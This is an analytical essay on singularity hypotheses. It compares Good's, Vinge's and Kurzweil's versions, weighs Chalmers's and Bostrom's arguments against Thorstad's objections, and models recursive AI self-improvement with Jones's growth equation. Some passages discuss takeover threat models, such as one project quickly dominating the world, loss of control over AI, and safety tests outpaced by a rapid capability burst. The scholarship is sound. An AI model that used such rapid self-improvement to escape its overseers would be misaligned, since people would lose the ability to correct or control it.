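# Singularity hypotheses and their priority among questions about the long-run future of intelligence

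## What are singularity hypotheses, and what does giving them priority mean?

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that technological progress will accelerate until it causes a sharp break in human history. In most versions, the technology is artificial intelligence (AI), and progress accelerates because AI systems help build better AI systems. The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by growing to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

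Whether a singularity hypothesis is true is a separate question from how much attention it deserves. People have used the word "singularity" for quite different claims, so it has to be clear which claim is meant before either question can be argued.

### Three claims under one name

The best-known version comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would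 be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good's claim concerns a mechanism. Its first half is nearly true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The second half needs more than a definition, because the step has to repeat, with each machine building a better one, and the gains must not shrink or slow down too much along the way. Good left the repetition implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper published by the research organisation Forethought, points out. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed the passage into a full argument in *The Singularity*.

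In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His claim was about the limits of knowledge. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future when they tried to extrapolate. Vinge accepted Good's runaway, but AI was only one of his routes to it. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He also described how the singularity could fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than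 most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off before any machine reached superhuman intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that progress follows a trend he called the "law of accelerating returns". As Anders Sandberg summarises it in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, yields better methods that help create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, and the growth rate itself increases. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it.

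Kurzweil's model starts with the world's knowledge, W, growing at a rate proportional to itself. This equation, W′ = cW, gives ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplies the right-hand side by the supply of computing power, which he assumes also grows exponentially. W becomes a double exponential, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially. It grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity at any finite date. The equations also don't include a machine that designs machines. Sandberg finds it unclear why the computing supply should come from outside the model; if knowledge fed back into that supply, W would reach infinity in finite time.

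One of the three claims could be true while another is false. Kurzweil's trend could continue for decades with human engineers doing all the design work, without an explosion in Good's sense. Good's explosion might stop at a ceiling that people had foreseen, in which case they could predict something about the period that Vinge thought was beyond prediction. Superhuman intelligence might also come from people linked through networks, without any machine building its successor. Kurzweil's and Vinge's claims even conflict, because extending a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence is the kind of forecast that Vinge thought would fail.

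Different singularity hypotheses also require different evidence. Long historical series of population or economic output can help show whether change has been accelerating, but Sandberg thinks they probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction.

Sandberg found nine senses of "technological singularity" in the literature:

| Sense | What it claims |
|---|---|
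| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates intelligence above the human level |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge and experience |
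| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, such as a posthuman one |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment it starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain reaches infinity in finite time |

He reduces these to three main groups, roughly Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Good's. Many writers mix them, and Vinge's essay uses several at once. Sandberg reports that almost nobody held the last sense in the table. But it is the sense the word "singularity" suggests, and it has encouraged readers to dismiss all singularity hypotheses as physically impossible.

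*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), a volume of essays published three years later, describes the singularity more broadly still, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. The book covers two scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves in a runaway process. In the other, people enhance their own minds and bodies until they are no longer recognisably human, or copy their brains into computers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes a template from Eden and colleagues, in which a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is machine intelligence for Good, technology in general for Kurzweil, and the capacity of human minds in the enhancement scenario.

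### The version in dispute

Thorstad fills in the template with the version that philosophers and AI researchers have debated most, which says that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this claim is false, but it is a fair target because his opponents would recognise it as their view. The claim has three parts.

In the first part, now usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

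The hypothesis also requires intelligence to grow "quickly", which is a stronger condition than it seems. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most defenders of the hypothesis mean something faster, with the growth rate itself rising.

The third part is a result far above the human level. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other authors require intelligence two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. But there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so "a thousand times more intelligent" means little. Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence for the sake of argument and criticizes the claims about its growth.

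Any part of a singularity hypothesis can be false while the others are true. AI could take over most AI research but improve at a steady pace because each advance is harder than the last. It could improve very fast for a few months, then stall near the human level. Or it could take two centuries to far surpass humans, which would matter a great deal but would give everyone time to adjust.

Authors writing in 2026 still differ on what counts as an intelligence explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance institute GovAI, requires years of AI progress to be compressed into months or less. This definition sets a minimum speed but no minimum level of capability. Singular growth, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, is at the other extreme. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be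 faster than any exponential without being singular, and its author doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Models that reach infinity are meant to fit for a while and then break down.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is a paper by nine economists, two of whom explain their choice of terms in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI. They observe that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI development that needs no humans. The two economists stopped using it as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up even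 when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

The choice of definition affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. Suppose that automated research delivered four years' worth of AI progress in four months and then ran short of computing power. This would be an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition. The growth would not be singular, and whether the machines ended up far above the human level would depend on how much capability four years of progress added. A person could consistently give this scenario even odds and literally infinite growth no chance. It seems best to use "intelligence explosion" for a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, whether or not the growth has a mathematical singularity, and to ask separately how far capability rises.

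### Credence, stakes and priority

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The stakes of a singularity hypothesis are how much better or worse the long-run future could go, if the hypothesis is true, depending on how people handle an intelligence explosion. A question's priority is the share of attention and resources it should get. This depends on credence and stakes, and on how tractable the question is (whether effort would change anything) and how neglected it is (how little effort it already gets).

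The priority people give a singularity hypothesis can differ greatly from their credence in it. For example, two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, each have a year of work to give. Both value the stakes of an intelligence explosion at 1,000 units, and both know of another question on which the year would be worth 0.01 units.

Suppose the stakes of an intelligence explosion are 1,000 units. Ana gives an explosion a probability of 2 per cent, but she believes that hardly anyone is preparing for it and that a year of her work would secure one thousandth of the stakes. Her year is worth 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.001, or 0.02 units, so she works on the explosion. Ben puts the probability at 70 per cent, but he thinks competition between companies and states will settle what happens whatever researchers do, and that a year of his work would secure one hundred-thousandth of the stakes. His year is worth 0.7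 × 1,000 × 0.00001, or 0.007 units, so he ranks the question lower than Ana does and works on something else, even though he thinks an explosion is thirty-five times as likely.

The numbers are invented, and people disagree about whether it is legitimate to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes in this way. Still, the example shows why we can't conclude that people should ignore an explosion just because it is improbable, or drop everything else just because one is coming.

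Vinge held something like Ben's premise. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a great competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. But he did not draw Ben's conclusion, because he thought people could still choose the conditions under which the process began. Tractability depends on what one is trying to do, so preparation could be worthwhile even if prevention were hopeless.

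Giving singularity hypotheses priority means ranking them above other questions about the long-run future, mainly which values will last, which minds will matter morally, and who will hold power. Those other questions would need answers even if no intelligence explosion ever came.

### How the dispute over priority began

AI researchers took up the matter formally in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including the chairs. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Some panelists thought non-experts felt a sense of urgency,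 partly because of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup on these concerns wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention towards "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's other subgroups discussed such challenges, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake.

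Yet the sceptics agreed that methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems deserved more research. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of its varieties, so that people could judge how likely and how dangerous each one was. This position combines low credence with modest priority, and the two are consistent. The weakness of the interim report is that it does not quantify the scepticism and gives little of the reasoning behind it. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a remark that progress in AI had been graceful and, by researchers' own account, rather disappointing.

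The Singularity Institute, a small organisation outside the universities, had already drawn the opposite conclusion about where effort should go. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues state its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis later helped to move philanthropic giving from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe, and that its weak support therefore matters in practice. He opens his paper with the AAAI panel's complaint about radical scenarios, and names algorithmic bias, transparency and distorted labour markets as issues with better evidence.

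The panel's chairs, Selman and Horvitz, have changed their views since 2009. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, chiefly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz co-wrote the 2026 GovAI paper, which tells heads of government that they urgently need to prepare. Even that paper calls an explosion a possibility, supported by preliminary evidence, and bases much of its case for urgency on how large the consequences would be if one occurred.

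## Does the philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion succeed?

In 2010 Chalmers broke Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another version, which weighs the effort put into improving a machine against the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad criticises both versions.

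Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises. But the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that more intelligent machines will be proportionately better at designing their successors, and there is little evidence for this. A weaker claim, that AI could make fast and dangerous gains over a short period, is much less vulnerable to the criticism.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

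The argument has three premises:

1. People will build human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers's three premises, which he calls equivalence, extension and amplification, together imply that there will be superintelligence before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the field. In 2010 he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

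Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. This condition doesn't make the argument trivial, because if machines lacked the ability to design better machines, that would make a premise false and wouldn't count as a defeater. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, because people, or the machines themselves, may decide not to build successors.

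Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such an emulation would be human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, found a gap in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, any beings able to think about the question would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and treated the evolutionary argument as secondary.

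Other critics doubt that an emulation would understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers sets this doubt aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The equivalence premise is no longer the main point of dispute. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence.

The extension premise depends on whether people build the first human-level AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that is easy to improve and produces more intelligent systems when improved. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent people. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve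 a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects that emulations would at least help researchers find an extendible method.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh asks why anyone should expect this. He argues that learning algorithms often plateau on a task, and no amount of adjustment gets them past it. He adds that better speech and object recognition had not improved deep learning itself, because people had made all the improvements using their own intelligence.

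The plateaus count against the extension premise, but the point about deep learning doesn't, because human engineers could take the first step beyond the human level. That point is more of a problem for the amplification premise, which depends on machines taking over the design work. Even so, a speech recogniser is a poor test of that premise because it can't design anything, whereas a machine more intelligent than any human could presumably do a machine-learning researcher's job.

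### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's runaway process, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds that creator by some gap. If this machine can build one that exceeds it by at least the same gap, and every later machine can do likewise, then, absent defeaters, the series will eventually pass any level of intelligence. If the gap is 10 per cent and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure, the series needs forty-nine generations.

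The argument requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in intelligence brings an at least proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor must be able to design a successor at least 10 per cent better than any the predecessor could have designed.

Without the thesis, machines could keep improving for ever and still gain very little. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. No machine in that series is more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. If the gains shrank more slowly, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, there would be no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about sixty billion billion generations.

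The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already exclude such a series, because they require each machine to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but a critic can still doubt that machines will keep meeting the requirement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy runs into the same difficulty in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his reply to Walsh. He uses Chalmers's induction to show how small improvements add up to superintelligence, but the induction can't be a reason to believe the proportionality thesis because, as he acknowledges, it assumes that thesis.

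Some people doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence, so Chalmers also states the argument without it. He needs only some capacity G, such as programming ability, that feeds back into itself. Let G(x) be the level of this capacity in a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest level of it in any system that x can create. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more G than they have.
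- Among the systems that follow, if one has 10 per cent more G than another, its G′ is at least 10 per cent higher too.

Other capacities that people care about, such as scientific ability, will grow along with G if a large enough increase in G always increases them too. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This version avoids the dispute over general intelligence, but the second condition is the proportionality thesis again, and someone still has to show that a real capacity satisfies it.

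Chalmers offers little evidence that one does. His main example is Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate through a long series of machines. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Restating the example in terms of design ability doesn't help, because Turing's achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average, and it isn't obvious that the systems he designed could design anything.

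I think both objections are right, with one qualification: Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold indefinitely.

Chalmers can restrict the thesis to one class of machines and a limited number of generations, but one example from the 1930s and 1940s is weak support for forty-nine generations of proportionate gains. He wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the twenty-six commentaries on his article had focused on it.

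A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the argument. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would probably bring diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument has to explain why machine design is different. One difference is that a designer can change a machine's architecture, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. This removes one cause of diminishing returns, but there may be others.

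If algorithms can't get much better, Chalmers's fallback is to make the machines faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Chalmers thinks such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond a human genius. But this would take hundreds of minds running about 160 million times faster than human ones, and the fallback includes no account of how anyone would achieve that.

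Faster machines could also design their successors sooner. In Chalmers's most extreme illustration, a machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The next generation takes one year, the one after that six months, and an infinite number of generations fit into four years. He accepts that physics rules out the infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the illustration is demanding, because growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time stopped falling at six months, say because of a long training run, growth would not reach infinity at a finite date. But forty-nine generations would take twenty-six and a half years, which is still "soon after" in Chalmers's sense.

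### Effort against resistance

Bostrom's version deals directly with speed. As Thorstad sets it out, the central equation is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low, intelligence rises quickly.

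Suppose that the machine does the design work and that its effort is proportional to its own intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant. This is exponential growth, which may be quite slow if k is small. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so that it falls as intelligence rises. Dividing effort by recalcitrance then gives dI/dt = kI². This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

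He bases the assumption on history. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom adds software progress and supposes that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months while people apply roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so if constant effort keeps producing doublings, the effort per unit must be falling as 1/I. Growth speeds up once the machine adds its own effort. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence goes to infinity at eighteen months. These figures follow if the machine's contribution starts out equal to the human one.

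Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he thinks one of these is highly likely. He gives several further reasons to expect low recalcitrance. People could quickly improve the first brain emulation, train a system on far more text, or run it on more and better hardware. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason why the gains should continue until they produce superintelligence. For example, people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent.

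Bostrom also suggests that only a single software insight might be missing, or that a system might cross a threshold beyond which its general reasoning drives its own improvement. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without giving evidence for it. This seems fair, at least for the single insight, which is possible but no better supported than many alternatives. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on his reading of Moore's law.

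### The burden of proof

Thorstad has five objections of his own to rapid growth. The first is that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so the hypothesis deserves low credence until someone provides extraordinary evidence for it. He compares it with the growth of the world population, which was exponential or even hyperbolic for much of the twentieth century. A model published in 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

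Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean that the claim has a low prior, that is, a low probability before one looks at the specific evidence for it. So the objection is only as strong as the reasons for setting the prior low, and those depend on exactly what the claim is. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months. But a hundredfold increase over fifty years would satisfy Chalmers's conclusion on his illustrative measure, and that requires growth of less than 10 per cent a year. Transistor counts have grown much faster than that for decades.

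Chalmers can therefore accept Thorstad's standard of evidence and still have much less to prove than Bostrom. This lets Chalmers defend the slow version of his conclusion, but not an intelligence explosion that takes months. He would still need to show that the growth could continue for fifty years.

### Ideas that become harder to find

A more specific problem for the amplification premise is that research gets harder as it progresses. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Similarly, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by greatly increasing its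 spending and staff.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it. Even a small decline would slow growth substantially when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

The best reply to the objection from falling research productivity is that research effort would grow too. A better AI system might help develop the next one, whereas a new drug doesn't help find the next drug. If AI research gets twice as hard while research effort quadruples, progress speeds up. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis rely on models that already assume productivity falls.

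The figures for Moore's law also weaken Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Thorstad concludes from the eighteenfold rise in the effort needed for each *doubling* that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional *unit*. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of the period therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. This fall is slightly slower than Bostrom assumed, but his equation still gives hyperbolic growth if the machine's research effort rises in proportion to its transistor count.

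That proviso is doubtful, and whether algorithms show similar returns is an empirical question. So the reply doesn't establish the amplification premise, but it does show that ideas getting harder to find isn't enough to refute it.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The "soon after" in the amplification premise can also be challenged. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a tenth of the time a process takes can't be reduced, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. AI research needs chips, and chips need mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

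"Halt" is too strong for this example. A process that runs ten times faster still completes a decade of research in a year, which would be an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition. The bottleneck rules out infinite growth and makes Bostrom's takeoff within minutes or days very hard to believe, but a takeoff within years is still possible, and Chalmers's "within decades" is hardly affected. The share of the work that is hard to speed up might also shrink, for instance if AI systems found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

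Physical limits cast doubt on the claim that each machine in the series can build a better one. Thorstad again uses Moore's law as his example. Engineers have shrunk transistors to about ten times the width of an atom, denser circuits are hard to keep from overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He argues that any other route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits, and that growth will slow while people look for a way around them.

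Chalmers agrees that physics limits intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are nearly as intelligent as anything can be. But Thorstad's claim is about what would slow growth on the way to the limit, however high it is.

Chalmers also counts resource shortages as defeaters, so a shortage of energy or money wouldn't make any of his premises false. But if shortages are likely, we can infer little about what will happen from a conclusion that holds only in their absence. He does add that foreseeable energy supplies should be enough for many generations of machines.

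A stronger reply is that better algorithms can improve a machine without new hardware. Thorstad answers that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time and may already be close to the best possible performance, but he doesn't show that they are. Until someone does, large gains from software remain possible, though that possibility falls well short of establishing that the forty-nine proportionate steps in the example would happen.

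### Intelligence and its inputs

Thorstad's last objection, that intelligence need not grow in proportion to hardware, is the strongest against Bostrom's use of Moore's law. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

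This evidence is inconclusive because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. A steady rise of 400 points a decade is linear in Elo, but the ratio of the player's expected score to a fixed opponent's grows about tenfold each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Chalmers recognized that this is also a problem for his own argument, which, if it works for one measure of intelligence, will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as its logarithm.

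Changing the scale doesn't change which machines people or AI systems manage to build, or when. The useful question is how much more AI research gets done when a given amount of computing power is added. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, assumes by default that the amount of AI research labour rises in proportion to effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy.

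Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on many questions at once, rather than all trying to answer one question more accurately. He imagined a talented engineer, Ava, and a machine that could duplicate her. Each new Ava would be as good as the original, while a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies might increase output roughly in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with her blind spots everywhere.

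Parallel work lets research effort grow with computing power even when individual systems improve slowly, so the evidence from chess and weather prediction doesn't refute the amplification premise. But the Avas would probably show diminishing returns at some point, and we can't determine where from the thought experiment. Bostrom's historical argument still fails, because it requires machine intelligence to have doubled along with hardware, and neither the duplicated engineer nor the change of scale gives any reason to think it did.

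### What survives the criticism

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* evaluates the recent criticism and concludes that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable. But the paper considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could change the capabilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, enough to matter for safety within a short time.

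Davidson and Kirk-Giannini concede less, defending both a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better support than the strong one and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They defend the strong version with empirical evidence and a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth, and conclude that both versions deserve serious attention.

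The middle position is better supported because it might require only a few rounds of rapid improvement, rather than proportionate gains for forty-nine generations. Progress could then slow for any of the reasons Thorstad gives. His objection that the Turing example is only local is also much weaker here, because the middle position is only about the next few steps. He also allows that declining research productivity may not severely threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

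Thorstad's objections don't show that the stronger claim is false, either. He says its falsity should be uncontroversial, but he mostly shows that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't given enough evidence for it. This lack of evidence is a good reason for low credence in superintelligence within days or months, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a tenfold acceleration lasting a year or two.

Whether the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" depends on the worry. If AI research went ten times faster for a year, developers and regulators would have that year to deal with a decade's worth of new capabilities, and safety tests designed for the old systems might be useless for the new ones. This problem would arise even if progress then stopped well short of superintelligence.

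Bostrom's fear that one project could quickly come to dominate the world needs more support than a short burst of progress provides. Thorstad points out that slower growth gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from less powerful machines has to explain how those machines could cause it. Both objections apply to a short burst. How serious they are depends largely on how long the burst lasts, which depends on whether research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

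## Under what conditions would self-improvement produce explosive growth?

Many technologies help with their own improvement without producing explosive growth. Better chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. GovAI suggests that AI could be different because AI systems may take over more and more research tasks, so each advance would speed up a larger share of the work.

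In the standard model, progress accelerates if each improvement adds enough research capacity to outweigh the extra difficulty of the remaining problems. Growth to infinity is much less plausible, because each round of improvement would have to take less and less time, shrinking towards zero. A short burst of very fast progress might need neither condition.

### Jones's equation applied to AI

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in which ideas get harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from its central equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

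dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed that it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
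- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones assumed that it is above 0. This is the fishing-out effect, which Thorstad illustrated with his pond.

If the number of researchers is fixed, A can't sustain even exponential growth in this model. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because a growing population supplied more researchers.

AI could supply the researchers instead. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that when A doubles, an AI system needs half as much computing power to do the same work. Suppose also that AI systems can do research as well as people can, and that they do all of it. The amount of research labour is then the number of AI researchers that the available computing power, C, can run. When efficiency doubles, twice as many fit on the same chips, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

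dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side, so the growth exponent, p, is 1 + λ − β. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and if p is below 1, each takes longer. The growth rate therefore rises exactly when λ is greater than β.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. A doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The same doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. Together these effects raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

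If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, the third 0.76 years, and so on. These times add up to about 7.7 years, at which point the model reaches infinity. Ten doublings, which make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take 5.8 years, so all the later doublings would have to fit into the remaining two years or so.

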